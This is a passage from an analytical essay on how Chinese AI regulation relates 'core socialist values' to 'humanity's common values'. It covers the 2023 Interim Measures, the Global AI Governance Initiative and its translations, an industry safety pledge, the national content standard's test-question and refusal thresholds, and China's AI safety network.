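To answer that complaint, theorists would need a fair way of finding out what people share. The best they have is Xi's link between these values and the United Nations, since governments of every kind have signed the UN Charter. Yet Zhang Sanyuan quotes the Charter's commitment to human rights and fundamental freedoms, and the Chinese leadership, which chose the shared goals to list, did not include human rights among the six.

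### From the doctrine to AI

Even if Zhang Sanyuan is right that socialist values are a particular form of common ones, a chatbot trained on the twelve values would not necessarily be aligned with human values alone. By his account, Chinese values are richer than the common ones, so the chatbot would learn patriotism along with freedom. The formula from Yi and Xie adds up how well an answer satisfies each value on a list, so the score depends on which list a developer uses. The domestic and international lists have only two words in common.

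An English-language law article proposes value alignment as a new approach to governing Chinese AI. Its author hopes that alignment will keep China's AI industry in line with both the values of the Chinese people and the wider interests of humanity. The article argues in detail for alignment as a tool, on the grounds that ethical principles lack enforcement, regulators mostly act after the harm, and rules lag behind the technology. It assumes that the two sets of values agree, but gives no comparable argument for this.

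The author doubts that one set of values could suit every AI system, and suggests a baseline of nearly universal ones, such as avoiding physical harm, with local choice on contested matters. This could be the start of an argument for the link, but the author would have to explain what happens when a local choice conflicts with the baseline, and whether the baseline or local choice governs political censorship. Instead, the author counts the domestic requirement that chatbots follow "mainstream values" as a kind of value alignment already in force.

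Chinese writing on AI can also link socialist values to shared human values by talking about who benefits. Lu Weihong and Zhang Tianjing (2026), in *The Value Orientation of Artificial Intelligence Development from the Perspective of Chinese Modernization*, start from the principle that technology should serve the people, citing Marx's remark that scientists should put their knowledge at the service of humanity and statements by Chinese leaders from Mao to Xi. They add that China will share AI with the world because its modernisation is peaceful. They do not compare the two lists of values, and a country can share its technology widely while disagreeing with its neighbours about what the technology should be allowed to say.

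In *The Goal of AI Value Alignment*, Gan Huaming and Peng Zeyu (2026) argue that AI should be aligned with the consensus values of all humanity, rather than with a user's instructions or interests or a community's values. This position is hard to reconcile with the synthesis reading. Although Gan and Peng do not mention core socialist values, these would fail their test because they are the values of one country.

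From humanity's consensus they select one rule, "natural justice", which they take from game theory. A participant cooperates in the first round of a repeated game. In later rounds the participant rewards those who behaved properly, punishes those who did not, and makes amends for any lapse of its own. Cooperating means choosing a stable and efficient arrangement in which everyone's weighted gain is equal:

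w₁Δu₁ = w₂Δu₂ = … = wₙΔuₙ

Here Δuᵢ is what participant i gains from the arrangement, and wᵢ is a weight that makes different people's gains comparable. Gan and Peng say that in human societies culture sets the weights. Their account explains how a shared rule can take local forms more exactly than any of the Party theorists' articles do, and it does not require one culture's weights to lead the others.

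Their evidence that the rule is universal is thinner. It consists largely of sayings from Confucius, Mozi and other Chinese classics, and they only conjecture that the rule would win a worldwide vote. They also leave open who would set the weights once AI systems join the game, and whether an AI would keep following the rule if it became so powerful that people could no longer affect the outcome.

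## The 2023 domestic rules and the 2023 global initiative

In 2023 Chinese officials wrote the two lists of values into separate texts about AI. In July seven state bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which require chatbots and similar services to uphold core socialist values. In October Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to accord with the common values of all humanity. Neither text mentions the other's list, although both lists had been in official use for years.

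### The Interim Measures

The CAC opened a draft of the rules to public comment on 11 April 2023 and adopted the final version on 23 May. According to the official Chinese text, six other bodies agreed to it: the state planning commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries of education, science, industry and public security. The heads of all seven bodies, but not the Foreign Ministry, signed it on 10 July, and it took effect on 15 August.

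Article 4 of *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires anyone who provides or uses these services to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", in the English translation reproduced by the AGORA database of AI laws. The same sentence forbids content that laws already prohibit. Regulators in Paris or Delhi would recognise much of the list, such as incitement to terrorism and ethnic hatred, but the bans on overturning the socialist system and harming the nation's image protect a particular state. That mixture fits Zhang Sanyuan's doctrine, in which Chinese values include the common ones and much else.

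A comparison of the April and July texts by Cai Peng (2023), a lawyer at the firm Zhong Lun, shows how far the CAC retreated on other points:

- The draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.
- The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final text sets no deadline.
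- The draft allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty. The final text relies on warnings, orders to correct the problem and suspension of the service.

The CAC also narrowed its security assessment requirement. The draft required an assessment for every service offered to the public, as the Library of Congress (2023) explains, but the final rule requires one only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The law firm Han Kun (2023) credits public comments for the revisions and sees more tolerance for immature services.

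The clause on values did not soften in the same way. Companies could bargain over deadlines and fines, but apparently not over the core political requirements. The draft said that generated content "should embody" (应当体现) core socialist values. The final text replaced this with "uphold" (坚持), which applies to the people who provide and use a service, so a company can show that it complied by pointing to the steps it took, without defending every sentence its model produces. But while the CAC dropped a vague ban on anything that might disturb economic or social order, it added harm to national security and to the nation's image to the forbidden content.

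The July text shows some sign of the copied agency phrases that the layering reading predicts. Its new articles on encouraging applications, sharing computing power and opening public data sound more like the planning commission and the industry ministry than like a content regulator. But the public record does not show who asked for them, and companies that commented on the draft wanted such things too. The science ministry's signature is harder to explain as layering, because its own experts had written in 2019 that AI should accord with human values, and the text it signed mentions only socialist values.

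Article 6 of the final text also encourages participation in making international rules for generative AI, whereas the April draft mentioned only support for international cooperation. So the drafters had international rule-making in mind, and the Party had put the common values into its constitution nine months earlier. A drafter who saw socialist values as China's instance of the common values could easily have said so. The text doesn't mention this connection, but regulations seldom set out philosophical positions, so the omission is only weak evidence against the synthesis reading.

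The Measures were still in force and still "interim" in late 2026. Developers had registered 1,245 services under them by 31 October, according to the CAC's notice of 20 November 2026, and local offices had recorded another 955 applications that use registered models. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) confirms that the duty to respect socialist values still applies. China has no general AI law, but Caixin (2026) reported in November that work on one would speed up.

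The police also inspect registered models. Lianhe Zaobao (2026) reported that in early December 2026 the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau complained that most operators still focused on making models "say fewer wrong things" (让模型少说错话), and that it wanted them to control how data and outputs flow as well. Companies evidently take the content rules seriously, but at least one arm of the state thinks they have neglected other dangers.

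### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in a keynote speech in Beijing at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of governments about China's overseas infrastructure programme. The *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) accompanied the speech. China's UN ambassador then sent the text to the Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). The first audience was therefore foreign governments, many of them in poorer countries, and the Initiative offers them much, including open-source technology, help building capacity and a larger voice in global rules.

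The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes eleven proposals. In the English version, the third calls on countries to "align AI development with humanity's common values" and lists the six values that Xi had named in 2015. The rest of the paragraph covers international law, terrorists, organised crime and military caution, but does not explain what freedom or democracy would require of a chatbot.

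Human control appears separately, in a proposal on testing systems according to their risk. Developers should ensure "that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The proposal does not specify which humans should be in control. A safety researcher would think of an operator who can still switch a system off, but a ministry that can order a company to retrain its model also exercises human control.

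Another proposal asks countries that supply AI to other countries to respect the recipients' sovereignty and obey their laws. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, social systems and social order. A European official might think of foreign interference in elections, while a Chinese content regulator could think of an American chatbot that tells users in China about Tiananmen. The Measures contain similar bans on false information and on threats to the socialist system.

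This fits the two-audience reading, because each official can endorse the sentence without asking what the other takes it to mean. But Chinese diplomats have used the language of non-interference since the 1950s, so they hardly needed a new strategy to produce it. The sovereignty variant, in which each state decides for itself what human values mean, explains the clause more simply. The Initiative also calls for equal rights to AI regardless of a country's social system, and for "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". We would expect similar wording from a government that wants to regulate its own chatbots without outside interference.

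As of December 2026, China does not appear to have amended or replaced the Initiative, although it has since published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. The Initiative supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. In November 2026, according to Xinhua (2026), the leaders of China's legislature considered a draft decision to ratify an agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization and sent the draft to the legislature's standing committee.

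### The Chinese and English versions of the Initiative

If the two-audience reading is right, we would expect official translations to blur or drop political wording. The English version of the Initiative does neither in its wording on values. The Foreign Ministry's Chinese text has the same six values in the same order and does not mention socialism.

The Chinese verb, however, is 符合, "accord with", which the science ministry's experts had used in 2019, and "align" is the English translator's choice. Someone who searches English texts for official Chinese support for value alignment will find this sentence, but the original does not contain the engineers' word 对齐. The translator may have chosen "align" to sound familiar to people in AI safety. It is at least as likely that "align" was simply the normal word, since diplomats often talk about aligning policies with goals.

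There are larger differences elsewhere:

| Chinese text | Official English text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers should also accept the jurisdiction of other countries' laws (接受他国法律管辖) | Omitted | Removes a concession to foreign governments |
| Opposes using *advantages* in AI technology (技术优势) to manipulate opinion | Opposes using AI technologies to do so | Removes a hint about technologically stronger countries |
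| Opposes *maliciously* (恶意) obstructing other countries' AI development | Opposes obstructing it | Widens the objection |
| Makes 社会安全, the safety or security of society, a condition of AI development | "Social security" | Suggests pensions to many English readers |

No single purpose explains these changes, which on the whole look like hurried editing. Omitting "advantages" makes the sentence less pointed towards the United States, which would suit a foreign audience. But the changes also drop the promise to accept foreign jurisdiction, which foreign governments would like to hear and a careful propagandist would have kept. "Social security" looks like a mistranslation. It hides a phrase that Chinese officials can use for public order, because anquan has a double meaning, but it is more likely to puzzle English readers than reassure them.

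### The two clauses compared

| | Interim Measures | Global AI Governance Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese wording | 坚持社会主义核心价值观 | 符合……全人类共同价值 |
| English wording | "Uphold the Core Socialist Values" | "align AI development with humanity's common values" |
| Who should comply | Providers and users of services for the mainland public | No specific party |
| Legal force | Binding | None; a proposal |

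The difference in legal force is not evidence for or against any of the readings, since governments bind their own companies and make proposals to one another. The two-audience and layering readings both predict that the lists would differ. The synthesis reading is compatible with two lists, but only if officials connect them somewhere, and neither text does.

The most useful evidence is that the CAC published both the Measures and the Initiative. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the CAC offered the Initiative's full text in Chinese and English. A commerce ministry website reposted the English version of the CAC's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and credited the CAC's site as its source. So within about three months, one agency put out socialist values for Chinese companies and common values for the world. The two-audience reading predicts this,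 whereas the simple form of the layering reading predicts that an agency will keep its own wording for every audience.

A defender of the layering reading can answer that an agency may publish a text it did not draft. Xi announced the Initiative, so its wording had presumably gone through the leadership's diplomatic staff, and no agency would rewrite a leader's text to match its own rules. This answer is reasonable, and it makes who drafted the Initiative the crucial question. I know of no public record that settles it.

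There is also evidence that the Initiative was meant for readers in China. The local government of Yangling, a district in north-west China, reposted the Chinese text from the CAC's site, and lcbackerblog (2024) collects five essays about it by Chinese academics. According to SESEC, Gao Lin, a CAC bureau director, proposed using the Initiative as a guiding framework for standards at a meeting of TC260 in early November 2023. Officials often praise a leader's new initiative in its first weeks, so Gao's proposal does not show that anyone followed it. But the proposal fits poorly with a two-audience reading in which the common values are only for foreigners.

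The two documents differ more on human control. In the Initiative, China asks research and development bodies worldwide to keep AI under human control. The Measures do not require this of Chinese developers, and they exempt research that does not result in a service for the mainland public.

The absence of this duty from the chatbot rules is weak evidence that the promise was meant only for foreign audiences, since such rules are an odd place for it and other offices have since taken up the subject. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025, describes draft ethics rules from the industry ministry and other departments. They require a second expert review for research on highly autonomous decision systems and on steering public opinion. Control thus entered domestic policy through ethics review, while the CAC remained responsible for content, as we would expect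 on the layering reading.

### Why the Measures stop at the border

Article 2 applies the Measures only to services for the public in mainland China. A company in Hangzhou that offers a chatbot solely to users in Brazil has no duty under them to uphold core socialist values. This seems to count against the synthesis reading, because officials who thought socialist values were simply human values would presumably want chatbots for Brazilians to uphold them too.

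The usual reply is that a regulator's reach ends at its border. A labour ministry that bans child labour at home is not suggesting that foreign children may work. The CAC routinely includes this territorial limit in its rules. According to Han Kun's 2026 survey of Chinese AI rules, it appears in those on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. The same limit appears in the rules on human-like chatbots that took effect in July 2026, according to Hunton's *China's First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect* (2026), and those rules also require training data to fit core values. The drafters of Article 2 were probably using a standard formula without considering people abroad.

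The clause's history supports the reply. The April draft already covered only services for the mainland public. In July the CAC added an explicit exemption for companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Han Kun's lawyers explain the addition as relief for developers and for companies that wanted to use AI internally. The official Q&A on the Measures repeats the exemption and does not mention the values of foreigners.

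The exemption also covers some services used inside China. If a multinational supplies an AI tool only to its Chinese employees, the Measures in principle do not apply, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The Measures do not define "the public", however, and lawyers disagree about services sold to other businesses. An engineer in Shanghai may therefore use a model at work that nobody has tuned to socialist values. This means that exempting services for Brazilians does not prove that officials see socialist values as something other than human values, because by the same reasoning the engineer's exemption would prove that they do not see them as Chinese values. The CAC seems to be concerned with what reaches a mass audience on the mainland, and much less with users' nationality.

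Still, the reply is overstated. Governments often regulate what their own companies do abroad, and the CAC could have required Chinese providers to uphold the same values for all their users. In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that deploying a covered model overseas would count as an export. The controls were still proposals on 17 November, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's guide to the export rules. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a duty to register such exports beforehand took effect at once.

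So the border does not fully explain why Chinese companies may drop socialist values when they go abroad. The proposed export criteria make the omission more striking because none of them concerns the values a model expresses to foreigners. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists the criteria as a model's size, its training compute, the sensitivity of its training data, its international ranking, and certain dangerous abilities or uses. The controls also would not cover foreigners who only use a Chinese model through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

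A commerce ministry spokesperson said that the controls would help to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Officials thus invoked human control for AI that crosses the border and left values to each country, as a consistent defender of the sovereignty variant would. I would not put much weight on one statement about a draft, especially as commercial rivalry with the United States is another obvious motive.

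The Measures are much stricter about services from abroad. Article 20, which was not in the April draft, lets the CAC have other bodies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. A foreign developer cannot defend itself by arguing that its model already follows human values. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that, in practice, foreign companies work through Chinese subsidiaries. Mercedes-Benz registered a virtual assistant that runs on a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and Siemens registered a model of its own.

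This is evidence against the view that the two sets of values are identical, which Zhang Sanyuan and other Party theorists also reject. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that socialist values are China's own instance of shared values, because a Chinese instance would naturally apply in China. But if that claim is true, the user in Brazil should still be entitled to the shared values. The Measures do not provide them, and the Initiative mentions them but does not bind the company in Hangzhou.

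## The companies' safety pledge and the national content standard

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies signed a voluntary pledge on anquan, a word that means both safety and security. The pledge resembles the promises Western laboratories make about dangerous AI. Many of the same companies helped write a national standard for generative AI services, in force since 1 November 2025, which lists violations of core socialist values first among its anquan risks. The pledge does not mention socialist values. Analysts disagree about whether the standard shows what the companies had in mind when they signed the pledge.

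### What the companies promised

The pledge came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the industry ministry's guidance. The English text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), carries the names of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu and eleven other companies. They made six commitments:

- to put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, and manage risks throughout a model's life;
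- to test models before releasing or updating them;
- to protect training data from poisoning, meaning deliberate corruption, and users' data from leaks;
- to look for weaknesses in the hardware and software that run their models;
- to tell the public what a model can do, where it fails and what risks it carries;
- to research the risks of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

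The companies promise to test their models by red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave. They also promise to check how reliably large models reason and make decisions, and how well they perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The text sets no pass mark and names no political subject.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the pledge with the commitments that sixteen companies from several countries made at a Seoul summit in May 2024. He found similar promises on red-teaming, openness and internal organisation, some in identical words, and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese text directly. He argues that China often launches a domestic project in Party language shortly before it joins an international one, because an idea needs visible Chinese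 roots to last. This is close to Acharya's concept of localisation, in which local leaders prune a foreign idea before they adopt it.

The Chinese pledge dropped the Seoul commitments' red lines. The Seoul signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The Chinese signatories promised only to set "realistic safety risk baselines" and to outline how they would find and reduce risks. None of their six commitments would stop a company from releasing a model with dangers it had found but could not fix. Singer suggests that red lines looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. He also notes that the Chinese text goes further on some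 points, such as data and infrastructure security and precautions for open-source models.

The second version appeared in July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, released it with Tsinghua University and other institutions. CAICT said the new Commitments Framework added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks, meaning risks from the most advanced systems.

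The addition on frontier risk is narrower than the announcement suggests. In the sixth commitment, companies now pledge to assess how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations. The commitment no longer mentions uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, which was the closest the 2024 text came to loss of control. A new seventh commitment covers international dialogue, sharing experience of managing risks, and training to narrow the gap in AI skills between countries and between people.

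Singer and two colleagues note in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that DeepSeek was absent from this second round. It is hard to know how much that matters. The framework's opening paragraph presents it as an initiative by members of a research network, and CAICT described working with the signatory companies as its next step, so DeepSeek may not have had anything new to sign.

### The pledge in English

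CAICT published the framework in Chinese and English side by side, so readers can check how the translators handled anquan. They mostly rendered it as both "security" and "safety". A 安全团队, literally an "anquan team", becomes "security and safety teams", and an anquan test becomes "security and safety testing". The December 2024 English text often put "safety" before "security". For data or infrastructure, the translators wrote "security" alone, and where the Chinese pairs anquan with reliability, they wrote "safety and reliability". These are sensible choices for an awkward word. The Chinese text has no political wording, so the translation doesn't hide any.

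The translators took more liberty with the pledge's audience. In Chinese, the signatories call self-discipline a key element in gaining 社会信任, the trust of society, while in the official English they call it a critical foundation for gaining "the trust of the international community". The Chinese version refers to promoting (促进) people-centred AI, but in the English version the signatories promise to "ensure" that AI "always remains" people-centred and "aligned with the principle of AI for good". As in the Global AI Governance Initiative, "aligned" is the translator's choice, and the corresponding Chinese does not use 对齐.

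This is better evidence for the two-audience reading than anything in the translation of the Initiative, where the changes had no common purpose. In a single text, one institution told Chinese readers that it was seeking society's trust and foreign readers that it was seeking their trust. But the change concerns who should be reassured and does not give anquan a different meaning in each language.

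### The national standard

TC260 first published a technical document in February 2024, then a draft national standard that May and the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025. Georgetown's translators, who worked on all three texts, find the final version much more detailed than the May draft on matters such as personal information and copyright in training data. They question how far officials can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

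The Standardization Administration of China and the market regulator issued the standard for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider may not collect from that source. After collecting, it samples the data again with the same limit, then filters all of it with keywords, software classifiers and human checks. Foreign data is allowed, but the provider must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, and the drafters did not specify a proportion.

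The drafters define unsafe content through a list of 31 risks in five groups. The standard also sets minimum numbers of test questions and of blocked keywords for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, terrorism, obscenity, false information | 50 | 200 |
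| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, unfair competition | 20 | None |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy | 20 | None |
| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine | 20 | None |

The first group follows the bans in the 2023 Interim Measures, and the standard adds a way to test for the banned content. It requires the provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and medium its service supports, and to update it at least once a month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, including 400 on core socialist values and 450 on discrimination. Subversion, national security and separatism, the most plainly political risks, require only 150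 in total. The provider chooses how to distribute the other 870. A company could therefore comply with a bank that is only a small part political, although political risks come first in the list and require the most keywords.

What counts as a violation depends on the questions. Alex Colville of the China Media Project describes a set of sample questions that a key body in the drafting process helped create and that is sold as a supplement to the standard. The set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, Taiwan's democratisation as an example of "undermining national unity", and hostile foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security. It is not part of the standard, and companies can write their own questions, but a cautious developer would presumably follow its examples.

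The standard's appendix sets out how to measure the results:

- **Training data.** People check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, and at least 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a pass mark of 98 percent.
- **Answers.** Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank. At least 90 percent of the model's answers must contain none of the 31 risks, both when people judge them and when software does.
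- **Refusals.** The provider keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the former and no more than 5 percent of the latter.

The questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. A chatbot that refused every question about China would fail, so developers have to train it to give acceptable answers. They also cannot rely on a filter to reach the 90 percent mark, because the drafters define the tested output as what the model produces before any other processing.

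A pass mark of 90 percent means that a model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still be compliant. That makes sense for political content, where keyword filters and human monitors can catch some of the remaining bad answers, but it would make little sense for help with a biological weapon, where one useful answer could be enough. The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons, deception of a model's overseers or loss of control, though a tester might put such content under "other content prohibited by laws". Frontier laboratories test whether a model is capable of something dangerous at all, and the standard has no such test.

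The standard also covers much besides speech. Providers must audit their code, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and watch for attacks through users' input. They must also let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, ideally within four clicks. Georgetown's translators rendered anquan as "safety" in most places because they think the drafters are mainly concerned with accidents rather than deliberate attacks, though the drafters' own English title says "security". Neither word fits very well when a user asks about Taiwan and receives an answer that the government dislikes, because that is neither an accident nor an attack.

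The standard is formally voluntary, as the T in its number indicates. It matters in practice because its drafters wrote it to support filing (备案), the CAC's registration process, where Colville says a model must pass the CAC's standards. The appendix gives companies, officials and outside evaluators a common way to judge each requirement. To comply with a requirement, a provider must obtain every expected result under it, apart from a few optional items. After launch, the provider updates its keywords weekly and reassesses the model after any major change.

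### Do the companies mean the same thing by safety in both?

Singer sees a "surprising consensus" in the pledge among leading Chinese and American developers that powerful AI needs safeguards. According to Colville, Matt Sheehan, Singer's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, has argued that the vague official notion of AI safety has begun to include foreign concerns, especially about existential risk.

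Colville thinks that both underrate politics. By his count, ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories contributed to the standard. Its drafting began in early 2024, so the signatories knew about it when they signed the pledge in December. He concludes that the standard probably shows what China mainly means by "AI safety and security" in the pledge, which is a Party-led project that puts political security first. He doesn't deny that the standard also protects users.

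Eleven corporate groups both signed the pledge and helped draft the standard, slightly more than Colville reports. Six appear as the same legal entity on both lists (Baidu, DeepSeek, iFlytek, Ant, China Mobile and 01.AI), and five appear through sister companies (Alibaba, Huawei, Qihoo 360, MiniMax and China Telecom). Tencent, Zhipu, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm and ByteDance's cloud subsidiary signed the pledge but are not listed among the drafters.

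But the overlap proves much less than Colville needs. Tencent has to satisfy the CAC to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, whether or not it helped draft the standard. A company's name on the list mainly shows that it takes part in standards work, which is ordinary for large Chinese technology companies. The list has 41 organisations, including the phone maker Oppo and the computer maker Lenovo. More than 200 organisations attended a meeting of TC260's AI safety working group in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The companies also could not have chosen a different order of priorities, because the state had already fixed the political prohibitions in the Interim Measures. The standard is good evidence of what the CAC wants, but it is little help in working out what DeepSeek's managers meant by a promise they made to a different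 body.

Colville's reasoning also fails when applied to Tsinghua University, which helped to draft the standard as well. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, told an audience in Shanghai in 2024 that AI could become like a new species, far more powerful than people, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". It would be absurd to infer from Tsinghua's part in the drafting that he was talking about political security. The individual drafters include a Wang Yingchun, which is also the name of the Shanghai researcher who wrote on the CAC's website about guarding humanity's long-term survival. Colville mentions that two of the scientists involved had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. He takes this as support for his view, but it fits at least as well with the idea that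 some Chinese experts work on both problems and treat them as separate.

One organisation can do both. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence run tests for problems ranging from outputs that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. It adds that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear. CAICT also leads the work on the pledge, so its staff could naturally use anquan for either kind of test.

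The two documents also come from different parts of the state. The industry ministry's think tank (CAICT) and alliance produced the pledge. The standard came from the CAC's side, and CAICT is not among its 41 drafters. A company can please both by promising the industry ministry what it has asked for and giving the CAC the test results it demands, as the layering reading predicts. But the penalties differ greatly. A company that fails the CAC's assessment cannot open its chatbot to the public, while one that neglects the pledge risks little more than embarrassment.

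A busy compliance department might treat the two as a single job. Most of the pledge has a rough counterpart in the standard:

| Commitment in the 2025 framework | Nearest duty in the standard |
|---|---|
| Safety team and risk management | Enough monitoring staff for the size of the service |
| Testing before release or update | Question banks, pass marks and reassessment after major updates |
| Secure training and user data | Checks on data sources, filtering, consent for personal information |
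| Secure infrastructure | Code audits, searches for backdoors, separation of training from live systems |
| Openness about models | Public notice of a service's uses, limits and models |
| Frontier research and prevention of misuse | None |
| International cooperation | None |

A company that has filed a chatbot can therefore point to work on five of the seven commitments without having done anything about catastrophic risk. Singer's hopes for convergence rest mostly on the other two commitments.

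The best support for Colville's conclusion comes from people who visited Chinese laboratories and officials in 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what four specialists learned around that year's Shanghai conference. Alvin Graylin reports that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own. Contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and control of information. Loss of control over AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Graylin heard this from unnamed people, so it is hard to check, but unlike the list of drafters, it is evidence about how companies behave.

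Paul Triolo attended the same conference and came away more hopeful. He reports that anquan has usually meant public safety and social stability in China, but that this is beginning to change. His main example is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which treats safety as an engineering problem and tests models throughout their development. Singer's evidence, by contrast, was a pledge by companies, so the two accounts are compatible if research institutes are changing faster than companies.

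Companies' conduct since then has not helped Singer's case. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and Singer and colleagues report that 01.AI and MiniMax joined in early 2025. Later that year AI Frontiers reported that none of the three had fulfilled them. It also called compliance elsewhere "patchy", so the failure is not unique to Chinese companies. But these companies are behaving as Colville would expect when they file chatbots with the CAC and leave a promise about catastrophic risk unkept.

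Singer also argues that the alliance's promises tend to become law. In 2019 and 2020 its working groups produced recommendations and an earlier self-discipline pledge, which he says laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the 2024 pledge follows the same path, its language on testing and risk could become binding. But this precedent complicates his argument, because the CAC used those rules to demand "mainstream value orientation" and "correct political direction". An industry promise may well gain political content as it becomes regulation.

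### China's safety network

The research network behind the 2025 framework is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Britain and the United States had set up government institutes in 2023 to study and test advanced AI, and other countries followed. China was outside the international network of these institutes when that network began, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains, and CnAISDA was its way of gaining a role in international discussions of AI safety. It launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Its members include CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences are also members, and all three helped draft the content standard.

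At its founding, CnAISDA existed mainly to represent China in international discussions, according to Singer and colleagues. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test models itself. It seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish the exact relationship. They concluded that the government probably backed it more to take part in global discussions than out of worry about catastrophe, although they thought the experts themselves were genuinely concerned.

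CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name puts "development" first, as does the domestic policy formula about balancing development and safety. Singer and colleagues think the difference may be meant to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home. This fits the two-audience reading well, because the same body puts a different word first for each audience.

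The initiative that CnAISDA distributed in Paris gives more mixed evidence. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警) and doesn't mention thresholds, which are central to the Seoul commitments, so the English sounds closer to Western safety policy. But the English version also mentions combating "the manipulation of public opinion", while the Chinese mentions only the making and spreading of false information. A translator trying to hide Chinese political concerns from foreigners would be unlikely to have added the reference to public opinion. Both versions mention existential risk, so Chinese readers of the initiative received that warning too.

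By 2026 CnAISDA was doing more, though still chiefly for foreign audiences. In July 2025 it had hosted the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people might use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door meeting of more than 70 participants on testing advanced AI and recognising other countries' safety standards. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists delegates from Britain, the United States, India, Singapore and elsewhere. Yao presented his team's work on automated testing and named three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and the erosion of people's ability to think. The institute's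 report still describes CnAISDA as "representing China" and as a platform for dialogue with safety institutions abroad.

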